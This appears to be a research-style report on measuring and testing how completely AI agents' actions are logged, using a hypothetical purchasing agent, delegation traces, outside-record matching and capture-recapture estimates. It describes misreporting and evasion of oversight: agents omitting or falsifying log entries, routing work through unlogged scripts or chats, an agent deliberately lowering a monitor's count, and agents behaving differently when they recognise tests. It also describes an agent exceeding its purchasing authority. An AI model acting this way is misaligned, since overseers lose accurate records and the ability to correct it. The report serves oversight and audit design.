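An action must be recorded when it uses the deployer's authority or resources. Each record then needs a label for the job it served, and some actions will not fit any job clearly. Treating an unclassified action as part of the renewal is sensible for retention, because it prevents early deletion, but it can distort the coverage figure. Counting the calendar change towards the renewal would raise coverage from 6 of 10 to 7 of 11, so a company could improve its score by leaving trivial recorded actions unclassified. A better rule is to leave unclassified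 actions out of the fraction if their records are complete and count them if not, which gives the lowest figure the evidence allows.

### Fields for purpose and delegation

The usual log fields, such as the tool and the time, do not connect an action to anything a person approved. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Actions that cannot be traced this way may still have used valid passwords and passed every check, which makes them look legitimate.

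In their September 2026 survey of authorisation methods, Surapani and colleagues list the fields that would close this gap. The examples here come from the renewal.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| The task or instruction | "Renew the laboratory contract" |
| Whose authority, its limits and expiry | The head of purchasing's, up to €20,000, until 30 June |
| The chain of delegation at the time of the call | Head of purchasing, purchasing agent, credit service's agent |
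| Inputs, with sensitive values removed | Supplier, price and length of contract |
| Outputs | The supplier's reply |
| The policy decision and any approval | Allowed under the purchasing policy, after a manager's approval |
| Links to the events that led to the action | The quotation on which the order was based |

The chain has to show an agent's permissions at the time of the call, because they may change during a long job. Each handover also has to preserve the full instruction. If the purchasing agent shortens "renew for one year if the price is fair" to "renew", a subagent's record will misstate the original instruction.

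Proposals differ over what counts as a record of intent. Surapani and colleagues count the instruction that connects an action to an approved purpose. The logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the tool and arguments that the model proposed as intent, and deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. A specification needs both the instruction and the proposed action, because a reviewer would look for differences between them.

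The values that determine an action's effect are easy to leave out of a specification. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has since been replaced by a newer working-group draft. Its minimum for audit records includes the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the action requested and the decision on that action but, as Zhao notes, not details such as an email's recipient. A record that met this minimum could show that the purchasing agent sent a message in the supplier's chat, but not that the agent accepted a three-year term in that message.

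Approvals raise a similar problem. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve each external email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's click to confirm, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, had no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log was complete, this one email contradicted the firm's claim that a person approved every such email. In the renewal, a manager's click in the agent's window would likewise be weaker evidence than an approval in the purchasing system that named the supplier, price and term.

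Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person understood and intended the result. Cryptography can prove only that the key signed. If the manager approved "the renewal", no field can show whether they meant a three-year renewal.

### Linking parents and children

The chain of delegation shows who passed authority to whom, but an investigator also needs to know which event led to which. Tracing software records this with identifiers, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adapts the method to agents. All records in a job share a trace identifier. Each record also has its own event identifier and a parent identifier, which identifies the event that led to it.

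| Event | Trace | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | renewal-17 | None | A buyer asks the agent to renew the contract |
| E2 | renewal-17 | E1 | The agent contacts the credit service |
| E3 | renewal-17 | E2 | The agent authorises the service's own agent to run one search |
| E4 | renewal-17 | E3 | The service's agent queries a register of debts |

Someone who finds E4 can follow the parents back to the buyer's request. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also record each change in the agent's permissions, so an investigator could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

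The method depends on each process passing the identifiers to any process it starts. If the purchasing agent's script starts a background program without them, that program's actions have no recorded parent. A launcher that adds the identifiers automatically would prevent this for programs on the company's own machines.

A record with room for only one parent would also lose information when a step depends on two, as the purchase order did on the quotation and the credit report. When agents cooperate without having started each other, as OpenAI's did through notes in a package store, the closest parent they share is whoever launched them. *Agent Flight Recorder* partly remedies this by recording the sources an agent consumed, each with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content. Two agents that read the same note would then have the same fingerprint in their logs.

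The link is most likely to break between organisations. The credit service has to accept the company's identifier, store it and return it. Surapani and colleagues find that current methods of attribution work well within one organisation but fail between organisations, where no single party keeps all the records. The service may have reasons to refuse, and the company may not want to share an identifier that reveals the size and structure of a job to outsiders. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, which the company could match to its own. They acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what it did.

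An agent could also attach the wrong parent, by mistake or on purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes a hash of the parent event from the requesting agent's log, which makes later changes detectable, and recommends a signed token when authority passes between organisations. But the trace, like Mishra and Sharad's delegation identifiers, does not show what an action was for.

None of this is a standard yet. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group, arguing that existing logs and tracing systems do not link intent, delegation and action across organisations. The IETF declined in July 2026, and the architecture remains an individual draft with placeholder field names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar sample record for agents that call each other, but it omits the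 call's arguments.

### Channels, form and protection

The channel clause applies FINRA's condition for texting apps to software. An agent may not use a channel until the company can record the required fields there. Leaving the recording to each developer tends to fail. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework that connects to 23 messaging services. Its developers had built a central reporter for structured events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypassed it and wrote their own log messages. The framework had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. As it grew from 91 files to 200, the share with their own logging code fell only from 37 to 34 per cent, which suggests that developers of new modules copied the existing practice.

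Yu proposes that developers write the audit rule once and mark the functions it applies to. In a demonstration on eight functions, eight short markers replaced about 195 lines of repeated rate-limiting code. This approach makes records more consistent, but a developer can still forget a marker, and the unmarked function will run without leaving a record. A checkpoint outside the program avoids this problem because a tool that isn't connected to the checkpoint cannot reach anything.

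The readable-form clause conflicts slightly with privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that records refer to a tool's output by its hash instead of including the text. A hash can show that a document has not changed, but nobody can read the document from it. The specification should allow hashes only where the company keeps the original for as long as it keeps the record.

Protection against alteration is the part with the most mature technology. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Signing a log later doesn't show whether it was changed before the signing, so protection has to start when each entry is written.

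None of these levels shows that the log is complete. In another of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that an agent's harness kept of its own activity detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. For every serious kind of action, the specification should therefore name a second record keeper, such as the mail gateway or the bank, whose records the company can compare with its own.

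Retention and access depend on who needs the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends different views for different readers. For example, an auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, its basis, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each deployment.

Finally, the deployer should report gaps it knows about, giving the channel, the dates and the kinds of action that probably went unrecorded. When an invented firm in Zhao's paper loses an hour of its approval log, an email from that hour becomes undecidable, and the loss is a separate record-keeping failure. Deployers will be reluctant to report gaps if every report counts as a violation, which was part of the industry's complaint about the SEC's sweep. A gap that the deployer reports promptly should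 therefore have lighter consequences than one that somebody else finds.

### An illustrative specification

The following specification is an illustration for the hypothetical purchasing agent. It has no legal standing, and nobody has tested it.

*Recording specification for the purchasing agent, version 1*

1. These rules cover the purchasing agent, every program it starts, and every agent that receives part of its work, directly or indirectly. The head of purchasing is responsible for compliance.
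2. The company must record every action they take with its authority, credentials or resources. An action is a request to a system, service or person. A batch of similar read-only requests is one action.
3. Each record must name the job or jobs it served. An action belongs to a job if it could have been part of a plan for that job, whether or not anyone authorised it.
4. The company must keep unclassified records until someone has reviewed them. An unclassified action counts towards coverage only if its record is missing or incomplete.
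5. Every record must give the instruction, the chain of delegation, the limits of the authority used, the parent event, the time, the channel, the result, and the values that determined the action's effect.
6. If an action commits the company or discloses confidential information, the record must also identify the approval, or state that there was none.
7. An outside service's work counts as one action if the service returns a record with these fields. It must list separately anything it did in the company's name or with the company's data.
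8. The agent may not use a channel until the security team has confirmed that a recorder outside the agent's control captures these fields.
9. Records must be in text that a person can read. A hash may replace a document only while the company keeps the original.
10. Neither the agent nor the purchasing team may alter or delete records. The security team must protect them with a hash chain and name a second writer for every action under clause 6.
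11. The company must keep all records for 180 days, and those of a renewal for the life of the contract plus two years.
12. Each quarter, the head of purchasing must report weighted and unweighted coverage for each job, unweighted coverage for all actions, and every known gap.

Suppose that the gateway's records satisfy clause 5, but that the purchase order's record does not identify the manager's approval.

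| | Action | Weight | Complete record now? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the current contract | 1 | Yes | Nothing more |
| 2 | Looks up last year's spending | 1 | Yes | Nothing more |
| 3 | Requests a quotation | 3 | Yes | Nothing more |
| 4 | Asks a manager to approve the budget | 3 | Yes | Nothing more |
| 5 | Issues the purchase order | 10 | No: approval missing | Add the approval's reference |
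| 6 | Files the new contract | 3 | Yes | Nothing more |
| 7 | Collects competitors' prices | 1 | No | Send the script's traffic through a recorder |
| 8 | Sends the supplier a forecast | 10 | No | Use the same recorder, keep the forecast and identify any approval |
| 9 | Obtains a credit report | 3 | No | Get a record from the service, or stop using it |
| 10 | Accepts a three-year term | 10 | No | Record the chat, or keep the agent out of it |

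Coverage is 5 of 10 (50 per cent), and weighted coverage is 11 of 45 (24 per cent). Adding the approval's reference to the purchase order raises these to 60 and 47 per cent without connecting any new channel. Adding a recorder for scripts raises them to 80 and 71 per cent, and nearly all of the weighted gain comes from the forecast. Recording the supplier's chat as well raises them to 90 and 93 per cent.

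That leaves only the credit report without a record. If the service does not supply one, clause 8 bars the agent from using it, and coverage becomes 9 of 9. The total falls because the agent no longer takes that action, whereas when the company removed the shell from its list of monitored channels, the total fell even though the agent still used the shell.

An agent could behave improperly even under full coverage. A complete record of the web chat might include an entry that nobody had approved the three-year term, which would satisfy clause 6 and also show that the agent had exceeded its authority.

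All these percentages also assume that the agent took no action for the renewal beyond the ten listed.

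## How could coverage be tested when unrecorded actions are unknown?

A real company could not be sure that its agent took exactly ten actions while renewing the contract. The Action Coverage Rate that Nian and colleagues define also depends on the total number of actions, which a company cannot get from the log.

Zhao gives a short proof that reading the log more carefully does not help. Suppose that in one history an agent sends two emails, both with valid approval. In another, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give both the same verdict. If the rule is never wrong, that verdict must be "undecidable".

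A claim of full coverage is easier to disprove than to support. A single action that the agent clearly took but the log lacks disproves it. To support it, a company needs evidence from outside the log that would have revealed any missing action. Financial auditors similarly check that a company's books are complete by starting from independent documents, such as confirmations from third parties, and looking for the matching entries.

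A company could test an agent's log in four ways:

| Test | What the company does | What the test can miss | Tried on real agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside records | Finds the agent's actions in someone else's records and looks for them in the log | Actions that neither record contains | Yes, on coding agents in a sandbox |
| Known tasks | Sets a task whose effects it knows in advance and looks for them in the log | Channels that the test tasks never use | Partly: researchers have planted gaps in agents' logs and replayed recorded sessions |
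| Process links | Checks that every program the agent started has a linked record | Work on other organisations' computers | In two case studies |
| Policy questions | Asks an auditor to answer set questions from the log alone | Missing actions, unless someone else knows the right answers | Partly: readers have answered questions about coding runs |

### Matching the log against outside records

The company chooses a period and an outside record that the agent cannot alter, such as a bank statement or the mail gateway's delivery log. It draws a random sample of the agent's actions from that record before anyone looks at the agent's log. It then searches the log for each action, by a shared identifier if there is one and otherwise by recipient, amount and time. The share of sampled actions it finds is the estimated coverage for that kind of action.

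The company should also look for emails that the log lists but the gateway has no record of delivering. In these cases, either the log entry is false or the gateway's record has a gap. Some cases will stay unresolved. As Zhao points out, an email missing from the log may have come from a person using the agent's account.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on five harnesses for coding agents. A separate process, outside the harness's control, recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed. The researchers then copied the harness's logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. In 84 runs for which they had fixed every rule beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 removed entries. The check for false entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

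In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the outside record of model traffic lacks it. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained. A company trying this for the first time will probably need to spend some effort on similar exceptions.

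The comparison also revealed a logging gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls. The rejected calls never ran, so a coverage figure based on completed actions would leave them out, but a reviewer may still want to know what an agent tried to do.

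These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox where the researchers could put a second recorder wherever they liked. A purchasing company would have to piece together a second record from bank statements, email logs and whatever else it could get. A log that contains 90 per cent of the payments may not contain 90 per cent of the price look-ups.

A company that rents its model may also have the model provider's records to check against. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside record exactly. Such copies would reveal a local setup that never sent its transcripts to the company's monitor.

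### From a sample to a total

Suppose a month's log contains 950 actions. The company independently finds 200 of the agent's actions in outside records, and 180 of them are in the log. Estimated coverage is 180 / 200, or 90 per cent. Because the 200 actions are only a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent.

If the log contains about 90 per cent of the agent's actions, the total must be about 950 / 0.9, or 1,056. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with marks is an estimate of the share of all the fish that they marked the first time. The method's name is capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

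*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 950 × 200 / 180 ≈ 1,056

where *n*₁ is the number of actions in the log, *n*₂ the number in the outside records and *m* the number in both. Together the two sources contain 950 + 200 − 180 = 970 different actions, so the estimate implies that about 86 more are in neither. Dividing 950 by the two ends of the coverage interval puts the total between about 1,017 and 1,117.

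*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula. The population must not change between the two counts. Every member must have the same chance of appearing in a given list. Appearing in one list must not affect the chance of appearing in the other, and entries must be matched correctly between the lists.

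The third assumption causes the most trouble for agents. Suppose the agent also took 500 actions through a browser that neither the log nor the outside records cover. The three numbers in the formula would still be 950, 200 and 180, so the estimates would still be 90 per cent coverage and 1,056 actions. But the agent would have taken about 1,556 actions, and actual coverage would be 61 per cent. A larger sample from the same outside records would narrow the interval around the estimates without correcting them.

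The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two lists of citations in a mathematical text that overlapped very little, partly because authors cite a result by its label or its name and seldom need both. A company would have the same problem if it compared gateway and browser records, since the agent normally makes each purchase through either the gateway or the browser. Mistaking a colleague's emails for the agent's would also inflate the total.

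### Checking the estimate against a true count

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro recorded sessions of agents running on two AI models and replayed them on a test system that separately counted every action. Three incomplete records covered the same work: traces from the agents' side, access logs from the receiving side, and the final state of the system, including outgoing messages. For 15 to 45 seconds of each run, Theodoro shut down the software that forwarded the traces and access logs. On average, 6.8 per cent of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

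The 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and the typical error was about four actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of timing and other technical faults, many of which occurred when the test laptop slept or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, which is too close to Theodoro's 90 per cent target to say whether the method met it.

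The final state was essential. With only the traces and access logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, because each outage removed the same actions from both. The final state missed about two fifths of the actions, mostly ones that the agent later overwrote or undid, but it helped because its gaps had a different cause.

In four earlier studies, Theodoro used agents' complete logs and deleted entries by simulation. The results show how easily the estimate goes wrong:

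| Condition | How often the 95% interval contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Logs lost entries one at a time, with exact identifiers | 95% |
| Same losses, but entries matched by what the action did | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
| The agent ran scripts whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| Logs lost 12 consecutive actions together | 56–57% |
| Logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show | 19–25% |

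The estimates themselves showed no sign of these failures. Theodoro therefore recommends reviewing how a system keeps its records before trusting an estimate. For example, the reviewer should check that at least two logs list every action on every channel and that one record is of a different kind from the rest. If a single trusted counter already numbers every action, its last number is the total, so no estimate is needed.

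The purchasing company would fail such a review because nobody lists the requests made by its agent's script, and none of its logs cover the supplier's web chat. Agents may also use scripts more than a company expects. Theodoro predicted that an agent with a script tool would use it for 5 to 30 per cent of its actions, but the agent used it for 86 per cent. Capture-recapture can estimate how many entries are missing from channels the company knows about, but it cannot reveal a channel that none of the records cover.

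### Setting tasks with known effects

A company can test coverage without knowing the total number of real actions by giving the agent a task on systems the company controls. It might set up a test supplier with its own mailbox, web chat and document store, then ask the agent to renew a contract with it. The test systems count every request, message and file they receive, and the company checks the agent's log for each one. The count should come from these systems rather than from a list of planned steps, because the agent may not do what the test's designer expected. The company should repeat the test for every channel and after every software update, and also run it with the logger restarting halfway through.

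An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows why the receiving side needs its own count. They altered a tool's output so that a failed software test appeared to have passed, before either the model or the log received it. The model traffic and the log therefore agreed, but both were wrong. The operating system had still recorded that the program ended with an error. This record exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

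Suppose the company checks 300 known actions and finds every one in the log. If the logger missed 1 per cent of actions, the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the logger misses at most about 1 per cent of actions, but not that coverage is complete. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no misses, the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*, with the same confidence.

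A claim of 99.9 per cent coverage would thus need about 3,000 clean checks. OpenAI could calculate its 99.9 per cent directly by counting traffic, but a company that has to rely on sampling could not support that figure with a few hundred tests. If one of the checks found a miss, the company would need about 4,700 in all. A logger that missed one action in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 checks, so a company can expect to pass only if its true rate is much better than the one it claims. By the same arithmetic, flagging none of Dai and colleagues' 84 unaltered logs supports a false-alarm rate of at most about 3.5 per cent.

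The checks also have to be independent. If 3,000 actions come from 100 runs, and the recorder either works or fails for a whole run, the company has only 100 independent checks and can claim only that the miss rate is at most 3 per cent. A pooled figure can also mislead if most of the checks are routine file reads. To claim 99 per cent coverage of payments, the company needs about 300 clean checks of payments alone.

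### Checking that every process has a linked record

Known tasks cover only the channels that someone thought to include. To look for others, a company can have the operating system on its own computers record every program that starts, then check each program against the agent's log. A program that the agent started is a possible gap if the log doesn't mention it or doesn't connect it to any instruction.

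*AgentSight* (2025) explains that tracing an agent's application misses what other processes do, while monitoring the operating system does not show what the agent was trying to achieve, so neither record is enough alone. The usual way to connect the two is to follow the programs the agent started, the programs those started, and so on. This fails if the agent schedules a job for later, because the computer's scheduler starts the job, and the agent may have finished by then.

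*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model an identifier and attaches it to the processes, files and network connections that the agent touches. When the scheduler later opens a file the agent wrote, the program it starts inherits the file's identifier. In two case studies, this connected a delayed program and a separate later session to the exchanges that had caused them. The tracking added at most 8 per cent to the time agents took on three tasks.

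Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their links are wrong. An identifier can spread too far, for example through a file that many unrelated programs read, or fail to spread. A company could measure both errors by starting a few hundred harmless programs, some on the agent's behalf and some not, and counting how many of each the tool links correctly.

Even perfect links would not guarantee full coverage. The script that collected competitors' prices was one program, and a record of its start does not show the forty web pages it read, so the company would also need to count network requests. None of this works for the credit service's subagent, which ran on another company's computers.

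### Asking an auditor to answer set questions

The auditability principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. A direct test is to give someone only the log and ask them questions that matter to the company, such as whether a manager approved every order above €10,000, or how long the new contract is and who agreed to that length. Nian and colleagues define a measure for this, the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the log. If the auditor can decide seven of ten policies, the score is 70 per cent.

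Scoring needs care because an auditor can reach a definite but wrong answer. Asked whether the agent sent confidential figures to the supplier, an auditor with only the gateway log would find no such message and might well answer no, even though the agent had used a script to send the forecast containing them. Someone who knows what happened has to mark the answers, so this test works best on a task with known effects. The scoring also has to give credit for answering "undecidable" when that is correct.

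Zhao proposes an experiment, which nobody has run yet, that would start with complete records containing known violations. Researchers would delete fields, entries or the whole independent record, then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, correctly answered "undecidable", or wrongly found a violation. They would also measure how long each check took.

Dai and colleagues ran a similar test with AI models as the readers. Three models correctly named the software fault an agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when given the agent's log, but in at most 17 per cent when given only the finished code. However, the readers could not tell whether a log was complete. Of 14 logs with a missing model reply, one model judged 7 unfaithful and another judged 8. They also judged 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 faithful logs unfaithful, respectively. People did no better at spotting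 altered entries. By majority vote, human readers noticed 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the others.

An auditor's questions can therefore show whether a log is useful, but they cannot replace an outside record.

### How brokers look for missing messages

Financial firms have the same problem with staff who move conversations to private phones, and they look for signs of the move in the messages they do have. According to the books-and-records section of FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), some firms watch for people who use an approved channel less than they used to. Some frequently revise their search terms and adapt them to their own business. Others test the companies that store their records by requesting records the way a regulator would. FINRA also criticises firms that review too few messages or don't review messages in every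 language they do business in.

FINRA's earlier page *Digital Communication* lists other places where signs may appear, including customer complaints, brokers' emails, and reviews of advertising and outside business activities.

For its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked eleven wholesale banks about their methods. The review reports that banks search for signs of "channel hopping", where staff switch from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. A message such as "let's continue on WhatsApp" would be a typical sign. Two of the banks also compared each employee's use of approved apps with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

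Neither FINRA nor the FCA gives a success rate for any of these methods. Eight of the eleven banks reported a total of 178 breaches of their internal policies in a year, and the other three reported none. Three of those eight banks accounted for 131 of the breaches. The FCA relied on the banks' own data and did not examine anyone's phone, so nobody knows how many breaches the banks missed. The FCA warns that a high number may mean that a bank is good at detecting breaches, and that a low number does not show that its controls work.

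The same methods would work for agents. If a renewal normally involves about six gateway actions and the latest one involved three, some of the work may have moved outside the gateway. The agent may also have become more efficient, so the drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a gap. Reviewers could also search logs for references to events that have no entry. If a purchase order mentions a three-year discount but the log shows no negotiation, that would lead them to the supplier's web chat.

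A deployer can also measure the success rate that the banks lack. It could send some test jobs partly through an unlogged route on its own systems, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they notice. If they noticed 26 out of 40, the success rate would be 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 50 to 78 per cent.

### Testing the purpose labels

A log can contain every action even if some are filed under the wrong job. If the credit report is logged under the general supplier review, someone who searches only the renewal's records will wrongly report it as missing. The company should first search the whole log for each action, then separately check whether the action is filed under the right job.

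One way to test coverage is blind double labelling. Two people independently decide which job each record in a random sample belongs to. They can read the agent's instructions and the surrounding steps, but not each other's answers or the software's label. The sample should include records that the software assigned to no job.

Their rate of agreement needs correcting for chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

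*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of records on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose they label 400 records as renewal or not and agree on 380, or 95 per cent. If each of them assigned a quarter of the records to the renewal, *p*ₑ is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 and *κ* is 0.87, which is high. If each assigned only 5 per cent, *p*ₑ is 0.905 and the same 95 per cent agreement gives a *κ* of only 0.47.

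A third person then settles the disagreements, and the company compares the result with the software's labels. For example, 100 records might belong to the renewal, and the software might label 90 of those and 15 others as renewal. It would then have missed 10 per cent of the renewal's records, and 14 per cent of its renewal labels would be wrong. Missing renewal records is the more serious error if wrongly labelled records face early deletion.

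The company should decide beforehand what level of agreement is good enough, and keep to it. Dai and colleagues did this when they used a model to judge how sixteen agent frameworks keep records. They required the model to agree with human annotators on at least 80 per cent of judgements. It agreed on 26 of 33, one short of the target, so they made no claims based on the properties in that sample.

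Error rates also need to be broken down by type of work. Zhao gives the example of a benchmark for detecting agents with more access than their task requires. One method scored 0.65 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its scores on six sources ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.60. For purpose labels, an equally simple rule would assign every record to the task the agent was doing at the time. Labelling software that barely beats this rule is of little use, even if its overall score is high.

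Ning and colleagues' benchmark is the closest test on agents' actions, but its annotators judged only whether an action fitted one task. It is probably harder to tell which job an action belongs to when an agent is doing several in the same week.

### When agents or companies adapt to the test

An agent that recognises a test, as Claude seemed to on some coding problems, may behave more carefully and keep to the recorded channels. Instructions can also change which channel an agent uses. In a small example, Theodoro explained the counting method to an agent and asked it to make the count too low. The agent avoided the script tool altogether in 11 of 23 sessions, compared with one session under ordinary instructions. It found no new way around the logs, though Theodoro describes the attempt as weak.

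Even if the agent hides nothing, a test can misstate coverage when the agent uses a different mix of channels in tests than in real work. Suppose a company logs 99 per cent of the requests an agent sends through its gateway and 50 per cent of those it sends from scripts. If the agent uses scripts for 5 per cent of its requests during tests, measured coverage is about 97 per cent. If it uses them for 20 per cent in real work, actual coverage is about 89 per cent. The company can correct for this if it knows what share of real requests goes through each channel.

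Matching against outside records avoids the problem, because it uses work the agent has already done. Known tasks are more convincing if they arrive through the same systems as ordinary jobs and look like them. Some should also be difficult or involve a broken tool, because agents seem more likely to leave the expected channels when they get stuck. The company should run these harder tasks in a sealed environment.

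People adapt to tests too. A manager whose bonus depends on 99 per cent coverage may find it easiest to check only against the mail gateway, which the log already matches well. Excluding awkward cases also raises the figure. Suppose that 8 of the 20 missing actions in the sample of 200 date from an hour when the log's storage was down. Leaving them out raises coverage from 90 to 94 per cent. Theodoro's treatment of the 23 failed runs is a good model because it gives the figure with and without them and explains why they failed.

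Someone who isn't on the purchasing team should therefore choose the outside records and draw the sample after the period has ended. The company should also report how many checks it made, because if a team makes five checks and finds nothing missing, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.
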